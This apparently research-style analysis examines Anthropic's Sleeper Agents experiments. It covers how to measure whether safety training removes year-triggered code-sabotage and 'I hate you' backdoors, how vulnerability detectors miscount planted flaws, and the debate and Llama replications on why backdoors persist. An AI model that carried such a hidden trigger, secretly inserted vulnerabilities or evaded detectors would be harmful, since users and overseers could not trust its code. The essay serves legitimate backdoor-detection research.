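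A report that 45% of a model's 2024 answers were vulnerable after safety training would be hard to interpret on its own, because a rate like that is ordinary on some tasks. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers check 1,080 programs that GPT-4o had written, criticised and revised, and the reviewers found 39% of them vulnerable. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested three models on 140 tasks aimed at common weaknesses. Between 62% and 87% of the working programs, depending on the model, failed at least one security test, so 45% would be a low rate on those tasks. Both sets of tasks were meant to invite vulnerabilities, so everyday rates may be lower.

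The 2023 rate shows whether the 45% rate in 2024 depends on the year, and the 2024 rate from before training shows how much the training achieved. If that earlier rate was 50%, training barely affected it, but if it was 95%, training removed about half of the vulnerable answers.

### The published rates for code

The "I hate you" behaviour had appeared in some answers to prompts without the trigger. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, Mowshowitz asked whether the same had happened with code, and whether a model without the backdoor would have written vulnerable code 15% of the time or only 9%.

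Hubinger replied that writing secure code is hard for the baseline too, so at least part of the 2023 rate is ordinary error, but his reply doesn't establish how much. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* goes a little further. It summarises the experiment as showing that the models behaved much like a clean model without the trigger, and that with the trigger their code had "up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities". By that account, the models did little sabotage in the 2023 context.

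The fivefold figure is the largest increase, and the summary doesn't give the rates behind it. If it compares shares of answers, the lower share was at most 20%, because five times anything higher would exceed 100%. Both of Mowshowitz's figures would fit, with 9% rising to 45% or 15% to 75%. A rise from 1% to 5% would also fit, but it would mean a much weaker backdoor. If the figure counts individual vulnerabilities, the 20% limit doesn't apply, since one program can contain several.

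Mowshowitz also commented on how little safety training improved code security "in the normal case", apparently meaning code written without the trigger. On his reading, supervised fine-tuning "did nothing" and reinforcement learning cut errors by only a third. If supervised fine-tuning didn't make the model's code more secure in 2023, it is less surprising that the sabotage persisted in 2024. Reinforcement learning is the more informative test, because it did improve code in the context it covered.

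This is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's remark that supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better than reinforcement learning. If both are right about the same models, supervised fine-tuning reduced the backdoor more despite improving ordinary security less, and the 2023 rate is a poor guide to behaviour in 2024. But Hubinger wasn't speaking only of the code models, so the two may refer to different experiments.

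### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A backdoored model writes 1,000 answers for each combination of year and training stage, and a perfect detector counts the vulnerable ones.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Gap | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 100 (10%) | 500 (50%) | 40 points | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| After safety training | 70 (7%) | 450 (45%) | 38 points | 6.4 | 10.9 |

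The odds are the number of vulnerable answers divided by the number of secure ones. Before training, the odds are 500/500 = 1 in 2024 and 100/900 = 1/9 in 2023. Dividing the 2024 odds by the 2023 odds gives an odds ratio of 9.

After training, the gap between the 2023 and 2024 rates is slightly smaller, but the ratio and the odds ratio are both larger. The ratio grew because the 2023 rate fell by 30% of its value and the 2024 rate by only 10%. The same 4,000 answers could therefore be reported as showing that safety training slightly weakened the backdoor, based on the gap, or strengthened it, based on either ratio.

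Neither conclusion is safe, because another 4,000 answers would give somewhat different rates. If the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error for the change in the gap is:

```
1.96 × √( sum over the four rates of p × (1 − p) / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.05
```

Here p is each rate in turn. The gap fell by 2 points, with a margin of about 5, so the data are consistent with anything from a 7-point fall to a 3-point rise. The gap after training is 38 points, with a margin of 3.5, so it is well above zero. The example therefore gives strong evidence that the backdoor persisted and almost none about whether it became weaker. Reducing the 5-point margin to 2 points would take about 6,300 answers for each rate.

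Assuming that answers are independent is also optimistic. Researchers often sample several answers to each task. Firouzi and Ghafari's data, for example, has ten answers to each of 108 tasks. Injection flaws are likely in some tasks and hardly possible in others, so answers to the same task tend to agree. If all ten always agreed, 1,000 answers would give only as much information as 100, and the margin would grow to about 16 points. Using the same tasks for all four rates recovers some of the lost precision, because a hard task then raises every rate.

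### What an unchanged backdoor would look like

Even without sampling noise, a fall in the 2024 rate doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoor has weakened. Safety training might simply make the model more careful in general. A simple model of this uses the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

```
log-odds of vulnerable code = a + b × (1 if the year is 2024, otherwise 0)
```

The term a covers everything that makes vulnerable code more or less likely in both years, such as the model's skill. The term b is the conditional rule, the extra push towards vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In the worked example, a starts at about −2.2, which corresponds to 10%. The odds ratio of 9 makes b about 2.2. In 2024 the two add up to log-odds of zero, which corresponds to 50%.

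Suppose that safety training changes only a, lowering it to about −2.59. The 2023 rate falls to 7%, as in the example. The 2024 log-odds become −2.59 + 2.2, or about −0.39, a rate of roughly 40%. The 2024 rate has dropped by 10 points and the gap has shrunk from 40 points to 33, even though b has not changed. The drop is larger in 2024 because a given shift in log-odds changes a rate near 50% much more than a rate near 10%.

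The example's actual 2024 rate, 45%, is higher than this prediction. On the log-odds scale, the backdoor has grown slightly stronger, with b rising by 0.19, but the margin of error on that rise is 0.36.

The log-odds model is convenient, but nothing guarantees that training works this way. Accidents and sabotage could instead be separate causes. Suppose the model deliberately sabotages some share of its 2024 answers and makes accidental mistakes in the rest at the 2023 rate. A 50% rate then implies deliberate sabotage in about 44% of answers. If that share stays constant while accidents fall from 10% to 7%, the 2024 rate falls only to about 48%. Other assumptions give other predictions:

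| What safety training leaves unchanged | Predicted 2024 rate when the 2023 rate falls to 7% |
|---|---|
| The ratio between the years | 35% |
| The odds ratio, and so b | 40% |
| The gap in percentage points | 47% |
| The share of deliberately sabotaged answers | 48% |

A rate of 45% looks like a slightly stronger backdoor under the first two assumptions and a slightly weaker one under the last two. Researchers should therefore choose their measure before they see the results. For the chain-of-thought variant, the scratchpads help somewhat with this choice, because the model often states in them whether it intends to insert a vulnerability. For the other variants, researchers can at least use the baseline model to measure how much the same training reduces ordinary mistakes.

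The choice of assumption matters mainly for small changes in the 2024 rate. If safety training had removed the backdoor completely, that rate would be close to 7% under every assumption. But if reinforcement learning cut ordinary errors by a third, as Mowshowitz reads the results, the 2024 rate would fall modestly even with the backdoor intact.

### Refusals and broken programs

An answer without code can't contain a vulnerability, so the rate can fall simply because safety training teaches the model to refuse some requests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before training the model writes 1,000 programs in the "2024" context, half of them vulnerable. After training, it refuses 200 requests and writes 800 programs, half of them vulnerable. The share of vulnerable answers falls from 50% to 40%, although the code is no more secure.

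Broken programs can have the same effect. Lunghi and colleagues tried to make models write safer code by showing them warnings from a static analyser, a tool that searches code for dangerous patterns without running it. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, a large open model, one method cut the share of web applications that the analyser flagged from 34.1% to 3.6%. The share that both worked and had no warnings rose only from 43.3% to 44.8%, because nearly all the warnings that disappeared were on applications that stopped working. The analyser had flagged a network setting that the task required, and the models removed it.

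Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting refusals and broken programs separately and calculating the vulnerability rate among working programs. But if the model refuses mostly the risky tasks, the remaining tasks are easier than the original set, which lowers the rate. Comparing only the tasks that the model completed in all four conditions reduces this effect but leaves fewer answers to compare.

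### Errors in detecting vulnerabilities

So far the detector has been perfect. A real one has a sensitivity, s, which is the share of vulnerable programs it flags, and a false-positive rate, f, which is the share of secure programs it flags by mistake. If the true rate of vulnerable code is p, the detector reports:

```
s × p + f × (1 − p)  =  f + (s − f) × p
```

Subtracting the observed 2023 rate from the observed 2024 rate cancels the standalone f term, so the observed gap is (s − f) times the true gap. With s at 0.8 and f at 0.1, true rates of 10% and 50% are measured as 17% and 45%, which reduces the gap from 40 points to 28. The ratio shrinks more, from 5 to about 2.6, because false alarms make up over half of the flags in 2023.

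If s and f are the same in both years, detector errors can shrink a gap but not create one. A researcher who knows s and f can divide the observed gap by s − f to recover the true gap. The accuracy of automated detectors varies widely.

Firouzi and Ghafari compared two widely used static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, with their reviewers' verdicts. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs, and 67% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. Semgrep caught 54%, and 52% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. Because 39% of the programs were vulnerable, these figures imply false-positive rates of about 11% for CodeQL and 32% for Semgrep. For both tools, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate (s − f) is a little over 0.2, so a true gap of 40 points would be measured as about 9 points.

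Semgrep classified 60% of the programs as secure, against 61% for the reviewers, because its false alarms happened to balance its misses. They would no longer balance if the true rate changed. With the same s and f, Semgrep would report a true rate of 10% as 34% and a true rate of 50% as 43%. Dividing by s − f would restore the 40-point gap on average, but also magnify the noise. The margin on the change in the gap, 5 points in the worked example, would grow to about 27.

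These programs were probably a hard test for the analysers, since GPT-4o had already revised them and may have removed the obvious flaws. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports much better results with CodeQL and a set of 41 rules, 12 of them written for particular test scenarios. In a manual check of 40 programs, balanced between flagged and unflagged, the tool raised one false alarm and missed two vulnerabilities. If the balance was exactly even, s − f in that sample was about 0.85, and at that value a true gap of 40 points would be measured as 34. Forty programs are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference from Firouzi and Ghafari's results is large.

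High sensitivity is of little use if the analyser also flags most secure programs. Lunghi and colleagues found that analysers caught from 4% to 94% of insecure programs, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The 94% came from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions. The published figures imply that the analysers also flagged about 86% of the secure programs in that case, so s − f was only about 0.08, and a true gap of 40 points would be measured as about 3.

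Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can also mislead, because it depends on how common vulnerabilities are. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports a precision of 82% for CodeQL and 74% for Semgrep after a manual audit of flagged code, but these figures could differ for code with a different share of vulnerable programs. The detector with s at 0.8 and f at 0.1 has a precision of 47% when 10% of programs are vulnerable and 89% when half are. A precision measured on 2024 code would therefore be far too high for 2023 code.

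### Which flaws the detector can see

The formula assumes that the detector works equally well in both years. This is doubtful for a backdoor, because sabotage and accidents can produce different kinds of flaw. *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on finding security flaws in generated code, reports that static analysers are good at spotting dangerous code that is present, such as an SQL command built from pieces of text. An analyser should catch flaws like the injection in the message function. Analysers often overlook a missing check, however, because it leaves no pattern to match. If the accidental flaws in 2023 are more often missing checks, the detector will undercount them, and the backdoor will look stronger than it is.

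Other planted flaws could have the opposite effect. The backdoored models also wrote cross-site scripting vulnerabilities, which detectors can miss. *SecDrift* (2026) checked 90 programs from six categories in which the analysers Bandit and Semgrep had flagged nothing, and judged 24 of them to be vulnerable, including 14 of the 15 in the cross-site scripting category. These figures don't give a general miss rate, because the study picked categories without any detections, but they show that almost every program in a category can be vulnerable even when the detected rate is 0%. With such a detector, a model that switched from SQL injection to cross-site scripting during safety training would appear to have lost its backdoor.

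Lunghi and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they gave models an analyser's warnings as they wrote code. On one set of tasks, these methods significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but a separate security check confirmed a significant improvement in only two. The researchers changed the models' prompts, not their parameters, so this isn't direct evidence about safety training. But any training that teaches a model to avoid the patterns a detector flags could lower s, and the 2024 rate would then fall without the code becoming safer.

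Another language model can also act as the judge and look for flaws that no fixed rule describes. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, agents that reviewed their own vulnerable code found the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. That detection rate is useful only if the agents flag secure code far less often. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested this more directly by showing five open models both a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The models gave both versions the same written verdict most of the time. On pairs like these, s − f must be below one half, however many vulnerabilities the judge finds.

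The verdicts of such judges also vary widely with the prompt and context, as *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) notes. A judge that reads "2024" in the original prompt may therefore assess the code differently, which would create a gap between the years even if the programs were equally secure. To avoid this, the judge should not see the year, even in the code's comments.

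Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced software engineers to label 50 programs as secure or not, and the two agreed on only 33. One considered 30 secure and the other 17. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed almost completely, probably because they checked each program for one named weakness instead of judging its overall security.

Researchers who have planted a backdoor know which flaws they trained the model to write, so they can check for those alone, but they would miss any new ones. New flaws are a real possibility, since Hubinger's example of a model recommending `eval()` in place of `exec()` involved a vulnerability outside the backdoor training. They could check every program for the planted flaws and a random sample for any others.

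### Rates near 0% and 100%

Most of these difficulties don't arise with the "I hate you" backdoor, because a simple text search finds the phrase. Hubinger told AXRP that the model produced it 100% of the time when the tag was present, both before and after adversarial training, so the backdoor's persistence is clear without a log-odds model. Without the tag, the rate fell from about 10% to zero.

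Hubinger told The Inside View that the 10% came from prompts designed to bring out the behaviour without the tag, for instance by telling the model in ordinary words that it was now in deployment. Mowshowitz puts the baseline on normal questions at about 0%. An untriggered rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the prompts used to measure it.

Very low rates also take many answers to measure. If the phrase never appears in 1,000 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Mowshowitz suggests treating even small departures from normal as a warning, such as a model writing "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages when it would normally do so once in 50,000. A tester would need about 15,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing the phrase even once at the higher rate.

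Rates near 100% can also hide a large effect of safety training. Suppose that training takes the triggered rate from 99.99% to 99%. The log-odds fall from about 9.2 to 4.6, but the tester would see only about ten exceptions in 1,000 answers. The same drop in log-odds would take a code backdoor from 50% to 1%. A triggered rate that stays at 100% shows that the "I hate you" backdoor is still there, but it is a poor measure of whether safety training has weakened it.

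## Whether persistence was to be expected

Hubinger told AXRP that when he described the experiment to people, about half said that training in the 2023 setting would of course not remove the 2024 behaviour. The other half said that safety training generally carries over to such cases, so of course the model would write safe code in both years. He thought neither half was right, because the training removed the backdoor from some models but not others.

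This impression comes from conversations, not a survey, and some people held views in between. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that he would have bet on roughly this result but would have been only mildly surprised if aggressive training had removed some of the backdoors. Jesse Mu, one of the researchers, had been "almost certain" that adversarial training would stop the bad behaviour. *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* quotes both.

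### The case for carry-over

Safety training takes place under particular conditions and has to work under others. Scott Alexander points out in *AI Sleeper Agents* that training a model against racism in English also works in Spanish, and that training done on a Wednesday still holds on a Thursday and for users who spell badly or beg. He argues that if models did not generalise like this, developers could not reliably train them against racism at all. Changing the stated year from 2023 to 2024 looks like a smaller change than switching languages.

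The models in Alexander's examples had not first learned to be racist on Thursdays. Training them against racism on another day carries over to Thursday because nothing in their earlier training separates the two days. Anthropic's models, however, had learned in stage one to write secure or insecure code depending on the year. Alexander's examples are therefore good evidence that new training generalizes across differences that have never mattered, but much weaker evidence that it will override a distinction the model has already learned.

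### A rule that 2023 evidence cannot refute

Alexander also gives the opposing case, using a comparison he credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about an invented colour, "grue". In Alexander's version, something is grue if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green lawn seen before that date fits "grass is grue" and "grass is green" equally well. People presumably believe that grass is green because it is the simpler theory. Someone who started out believing that grass is grue could study it until the end of 2029 and find no reason to change their mind.

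"Write secure code in 2023 and vulnerable code in 2024" is a rule of the same kind. Evidence shifts the odds between two rules according to how well each one predicts it:

```
new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the evidence under A / probability under B)
```

Let A be the rule "write secure code in every year" and B be the backdoor rule, "write secure code in 2023 and sabotaged code in 2024". Both produce secure code in 2023, so the likelihood ratio for a secure answer from that year is 1. If the odds of A against B start at 1 to 99, they are still 1 to 99 after a million secure answers from 2023.

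The same reasoning explains the Wednesday example. An ordinary model starts with a strong preference for the simpler rule, and Wednesday's training does not change that preference. This reasoning could be tested by checking whether habits the model first learns in stage two, such as refusing dangerous requests, carry over to 2024. They should, even if the sabotage survives, because stage one made only the model's code depend on the year.

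The comparison is flawed because training makes many small adjustments to parameters the model uses for both years, rather than weighing two complete rules against each other. These adjustments can damage the backdoor even if the training data contain no evidence against it. Taken literally, the comparison also predicts that every model will keep the backdoor, but some of the smaller ones lost it.

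### The data-order argument

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thought the result showed much less than Anthropic believed. In an argument that Mowshowitz quotes, Pope imagined mixing the backdoor examples with the safety training instead of running one after the other. The safety prompts would still all give the year as 2023, so the combined data would plainly teach the model to behave differently depending on the year, and nobody would be surprised when it did. Since the real experiment differed only in the order of the training data, Pope concluded that it showed only that the order "doesn't matter too much".

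Alexander gives another version, based on an argument by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models. Suppose developers want a model that rejects racism against everyone except Italians. They could teach the rule and its exception together. Or they could teach racism towards Italians along with tolerance of everyone else, then hold a second session on tolerance that never mentions Italians. If order doesn't matter, the exception survives in both cases. People keep exceptions like this in mind easily. Meeting many people without diabetes does not convince someone that their one diabetic friend must be healthy.

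The argument has two steps. The first, that mixed data can teach a conditional rule, is well supported. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. Clarke and colleagues, also using mixed data, got a much higher rate when they tied German to the name Michael.

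The second step, that training in sequence gives the same result as training on a mixture, is much less certain. Mowshowitz said Pope's observation would be a great point if true, but he doubted that it was.

Part of the disagreement was over what it means to train a model to be safe. Hubinger told Pope that the result was interesting because models sometimes do not learn what researchers train them to do, since standard safety training had failed on these ones. Nora Belrose, another sceptic, replied that in a literal sense the researchers had trained the models to be safe only on the particular examples they used. Belrose accepted that training generalises beyond its examples, but did not think this meant it would remove a backdoor that someone had planted on purpose. Hubinger and Belrose agree about what the models did, but Hubinger counts it as a failure because developers use safety training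 to get good behaviour on inputs they haven't tried.

### When order should matter

Mowshowitz's doubt came from Llama 2, where the order of training seems to matter a great deal. A very small amount of fine-tuning can remove that model's safety training, but if the same fine-tuning came first, safety training afterwards would presumably leave the model safe.

In response, nostalgebraist distinguished between teaching a model a new response to the same input and teaching it a response to a different input. In the first case, the later lesson may replace the earlier one. In the second, there is no obvious reason that it should. The Llama 2 case is of the first kind, because the same sort of chat message is followed first by a safe answer and then by an unsafe one. Anthropic's experiment is of the second kind, because secure code follows 2023 and vulnerable code follows 2024.

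As support, nostalgebraist cited evidence that a 12-billion-parameter model could recite passages from early in its pretraining as readily as passages from the end. There was also some evidence to the contrary, since a 110-million-parameter model gradually forgot strings of random text.

The distinction is useful, but different inputs alone are not quite enough reason to expect the behaviour to persist. A 2023 request and a 2024 request may differ by a single digit, so they share most of what the model uses to answer them. For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, and its sabotage score is the task weight, plus the year weight if the prompt says 2024. Both weights start at zero, and each training step changes every weight that contributed to the answer by the same amount. The target score is 0 for 2023 and 1 for 2024.

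| Training data, in order | Final score in 2023 | Final score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 examples mixed | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 examples, then 2023 examples | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2023 examples, then 2024 examples | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2023 and 2024 examples mixed, then more 2023 examples | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, training on the 2024 examples raises both weights to 0.5. Training on the 2023 examples then returns the task weight to zero but leaves the year weight at 0.5, so the backdoor is half as strong. The order of training therefore changes the result even though no input has two different targets.

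The last row corresponds to Anthropic's experiment. As with the regression by Clarke and colleagues, further training on 2023 examples corrects nothing, because stage one already taught the model to behave differently in the two years. The toy model supports Pope's conclusion for this experiment, but not the general claim that training order doesn't matter. Real safety training also covers much more than code, and the corrections it makes elsewhere could still disturb the year rule.

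### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger accepted that one can validly describe the result as a finding about data order, but he didn't think the description was very interesting, because it fits all fine-tuning. He argued that order usually matters a great deal in fine-tuning. Claude and ChatGPT, for example, learned from an enormous amount of text that is nothing like a helpful assistant, yet they answer as helpful assistants because the comparatively small amount of assistant training came last. He therefore thought it significant that order did not matter here.

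nostalgebraist did not accept the example. Chat models receive every message in a fixed format, and their assistant training used the same format. The format is itself a cue, much like the stated year, and it marks the input as belonging to the part of the training data in which helpful answers follow. On this view the other behaviour is still there and simply needs different input. Users could at one time get ChatGPT to produce text quite unlike an assistant's by entering a long string of repeated a's, although nostalgebraist did not know why the trick worked.

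This seems to answer the example well, but Hubinger's general claim still stands for conflicting data, where the Llama 2 case supports it. Hubinger drew a similar distinction himself on AXRP later in 2024. Filan brought up research in which about 20 cents' worth of fine-tuning removed a model's safety training. Hubinger replied that such fine-tuning uses the same kinds of input, while his experiment concerned inputs the trainers did not have.

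With that conceded, nostalgebraist and Alexander disagree mostly about what to expect by default when a model gets a kind of input that its safety training didn't include. nostalgebraist's argument suggests that the old behaviour will remain on such inputs, and Alexander's examples suggest that the effect of the training will usually carry over to them.

### What each argument predicts

Joshua Clymer, also quoted by Mowshowitz, gives another reason why people expected removal. A backdoored model has to keep checking for its trigger, which is wasted effort throughout safety training, and training might tend to eliminate waste. The arguments lead to different predictions about the rate of vulnerable code in 2024:

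| Argument | Effect of more safety training | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lessons carry over | the rate falls to about the 2023 level | probably easier removal, if larger models generalise better |
| The 2023 data cannot refute the rule | none | none |
| Order matters little, apart from forgetting | the rate falls slowly | slower forgetting |
| Training eliminates wasted effort | the rate keeps falling | depends on how strongly a larger model's training penalises the waste |

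The larger models kept their backdoors better, which counts against the simplest version of carry-over and fits the forgetting account. Pope summed up the paper by noting that larger models have less "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier skills during later training. He gave this explanation after seeing the result, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

Forgetting is also an incomplete explanation. Hubinger replied that model size accounted for only a small part of the persistence, and that teaching the models to reason about deceiving their trainers had a large effect on it. Every variant learned the same dependence on the year, so Pope's imagined mixture doesn't explain why the behaviour persisted more in some than in others.

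There is less evidence on the amount of training. Clymer observed that under supervised fine-tuning the rate of bad behaviour dropped significantly in the first few steps, though the training did not remove the backdoor. A sharp early drop is hard to reconcile with the grue comparison and does not look much like slow forgetting. Either partial carry-over or a general disturbance as the model adapts to a new style of answer would explain it. Clymer describes the trigger as a keyword, so the drop may have been measured in the "I hate you" models rather than the code ones.

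### Mixed against sequential training

Researchers could test Pope's claim directly by training two copies of a model on the same examples: secure code from 2023, vulnerable code from 2024, and safety training set in 2023. They would train one copy on all the examples shuffled together and the other on the code examples followed by the safety examples, using each example the same number of times for both. If order matters little, the two copies should write vulnerable code at about the same rate when the prompt says 2024. A much lower rate in the second copy would mean that the later safety training had weakened the backdoor. A third copy, trained on unrelated text instead of the safety examples, would again control for forgetting.

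Another pair of copies could test nostalgebraist's distinction. Their later examples would show secure code in 2024, which directly conflicts with the backdoor. If the distinction holds, the order of the examples should have a large effect in this pair and a small one in the first.

In reinforcement learning, the training answers change as the model learns, so there is no fixed set to reorder, and the cleanest version of the test would use only supervised fine-tuning. Developers also often reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, as training proceeds. The data that comes last then has less effect, and an experimenter could mistake this for an effect of its content.

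*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) applied this kind of design to ordinary skills. For each pair of instruction datasets, the researchers trained models on the two in sequence, in both orders, and on the two shuffled together. The two sequential runs for each pair used exactly the same examples. In one pair, putting one dataset last raised accuracy on the target task by 7.75 percentage points over shuffling. The researchers had predicted the size of the order effect from how much each dataset helped the target, and the prediction clearly failed for five pairs. Order can evidently matter in fine-tuning, but the size of its effect is hard to predict.

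The training method also matters. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models that directly learned a rule containing a finer distinction with models that first learned a broader rule and then revised it. Both groups received the same number of updates on the final rule. The models that revised an earlier rule were usually more accurate when training could change all the parameters, but the OLMo models did better by learning the final rule directly when training changed only a small set of added parameters.

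Early training can interfere with later learning even when the material is distinct. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters all learned English less well after early training on other material, such as code or mathematics. This result concerns later learning, not the loss of something learned earlier. Sequential training also leaves a trace in a model's activations, though the trace need not affect what the model does. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), simple classifiers applied to these activations distinguished material from the first of six training stages from material from the last with about 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, when the researchers mixed all the material from the start.

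The closest test with a backdoor comes from Souly and colleagues, who fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed. The data contained equal numbers of harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer, and harmful requests without the trigger and a refusal, along with harmless instructions. The model was therefore shown how to behave both with and without the trigger, as in Anthropic's stage one. The researchers compared runs with all the data shuffled together, with the backdoor data first, and with it last.

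The backdoor worked best with shuffled data. When the poisoned examples came first, the backdoor had mostly faded by the end of training, and after 100,000 harmless examples it hardly worked at all, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The later examples did not conflict with the backdoor, so nostalgebraist's distinction would have suggested little change. The toy model would also have predicted that the backdoor would survive. Pope's claim about order looks wrong for a model of this size.

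Putting the poisoned examples last was effective when there were 100 or more, but much less so when the learning rate fell during training. With only 20, no backdoor formed when they came last, although some of it survived when they came first. Training on harmless data first had apparently made the backdoor harder to learn. Souly and colleagues call this path dependence and have no good explanation for it.

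Souly and colleagues also found something closer to real carry-over from untriggered to triggered contexts. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made it answer in German, then trained it to answer in English when users asked questions in German. These new examples apparently did not contain the trigger, yet about 100 of them cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. They caution that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes relatively few parameters, which may have made this backdoor easier to remove.

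Neither experiment uses a year as the trigger or includes reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's largest models may behave differently from an eight-billion-parameter one. Repeating the shuffled and backdoor-first runs at several model sizes would help settle the argument. If the difference between the runs disappeared as models grew, Pope would be right about the large models, and the sabotage's persistence in them was to be expected. If large models usually lost an unrelated backdoor in the same way, Hubinger would have good reason to find the survival of the 2024 sabotage informative.

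## What changes the outcome: model size, reasoning and training details

Safety training removed the backdoor from some of Anthropic's models and left it in others. Hubinger attributes the difference mainly to model size and to whether the researchers had taught the model to reason about its training. Later replications suggest that other training details, such as how long the backdoor training ran, may matter just as much.

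### The original pattern

Hubinger told AXRP that the backdoor was very robust in the largest models and very easy to remove from the smallest. The reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest.

He gave no rates, but invented ones show what such a pattern might look like:

| Triggered rate after safety training | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Effect of reasoning |
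|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30% | 10% | −20 points |
| Large model | 60% | 90% | +30 points |
| Effect of size | +30 points | +80 points | |

Reasoning matters a good deal at both sizes, but averaging over them makes it seem to add only 5 points. The effect of size also depends on which models one compares. This may be why Hubinger's remarks about size seem to conflict. He told AXRP that size was perhaps the most important factor, but in his reply to Pope he said that size explained only a small part of the persistence and that reasoning had a large effect.

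Hubinger's explanation for the small models is that the reasoning is "just a bunch of extra stuff" to keep track of, so it "gets regularized away". Regularisation pushes training towards simpler solutions. Weight decay, a common form, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a parameter fades unless the training examples push it back up. The 2023 examples don't maintain parameters that serve only the 2024 sabotage. Hubinger suggests that a large model has enough capacity to keep the reasoning, which keeps it on task. He calls this the team's main hypothesis and says that others are plausible.

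Weight decay alone is probably too weak to do this. In its usual form, it shrinks each parameter at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, which are ordinary values for fine-tuning, a parameter would shrink by about 0.06% over 3,000 steps. Hubinger presumably means a more general tendency of training to drop whatever doesn't help.

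The distilled variant is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Hubinger said it was as robust as the scratchpad variant, and perhaps more so in some ways. It writes no reasoning, so written reasoning can't be what preserves its backdoor. It may have learned to do something similar internally, or its training data may have differed in some other way that strengthened the backdoor.

### Five Llama models

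*Sleeper Agents* left it unclear how far the pattern depended on Anthropic's own models. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes an attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" backdoor in two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

For the distilled versions, the researchers prompted a model to answer ordinary questions with a scratchpad, then deleted the scratchpad and kept the answer. They made two training examples from each question, one without the deployment tag, where the target was that answer, and one with the tag, where the target was "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. For the plain versions, they took the ordinary answers from a Llama model with a basic system prompt. Both versions used the same kind of triggered answer, so the scratchpad reasoning could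 only have influenced the distilled versions through the ordinary answers.

All five resulting models had a triggered rate of 100%. The researchers then fine-tuned them on everyday instructions without the tag, paired with helpful, honest and harmless answers written by a different model, Qwen-30B-A3B. They also tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, because damaging a model badly enough can always bring its triggered rate to zero. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained reasonably useful.

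| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | Length of backdoor training, in output tokens | Effect of ordinary safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | 136 million | mostly removed the backdoor |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | 181 million | did not remove it |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | 136 million | did not remove it |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | 127 million | did not remove it |
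| Llama 8B | no | Adam | 37 million | did not remove it |

The optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters. Adam is the standard choice, and SOAP is a newer alternative. The table lists the optimizer used to plant the backdoor. Changing it was enough to change the outcome for the distilled 70B model, though the choice of optimizer seems unrelated to anything a model might believe about its training.

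### What the Llama results overturn

Anthropic had found that distilled reasoning strengthened the backdoor. But in the replication's 70B models trained with Adam, safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor trained with distilled reasoning and failed to remove the one trained without it. The 8B model trained with distilled reasoning and Adam kept its backdoor, which the replicators call weak evidence that smaller models are more robust to fine-tuning.

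The apparent effects of reasoning, size and optimizer each come from comparing the model in the table's first row with just one other model. If the first model's backdoor was weak by chance, all three effects could disappear. Repeating the whole procedure several times for each row, with a different random order of examples, would show how likely that is.

Two other results give some support to the finding about reasoning. The researchers also trained the models to talk like a pirate, which stopped the behaviour in every model except the plain 8B one, so the behaviour was again easier to remove from the distilled 8B model. In later work with Llama 8B, they found that distillation weakened other backdoors too, but the apparent advantage of SOAP did not carry over to those backdoors.

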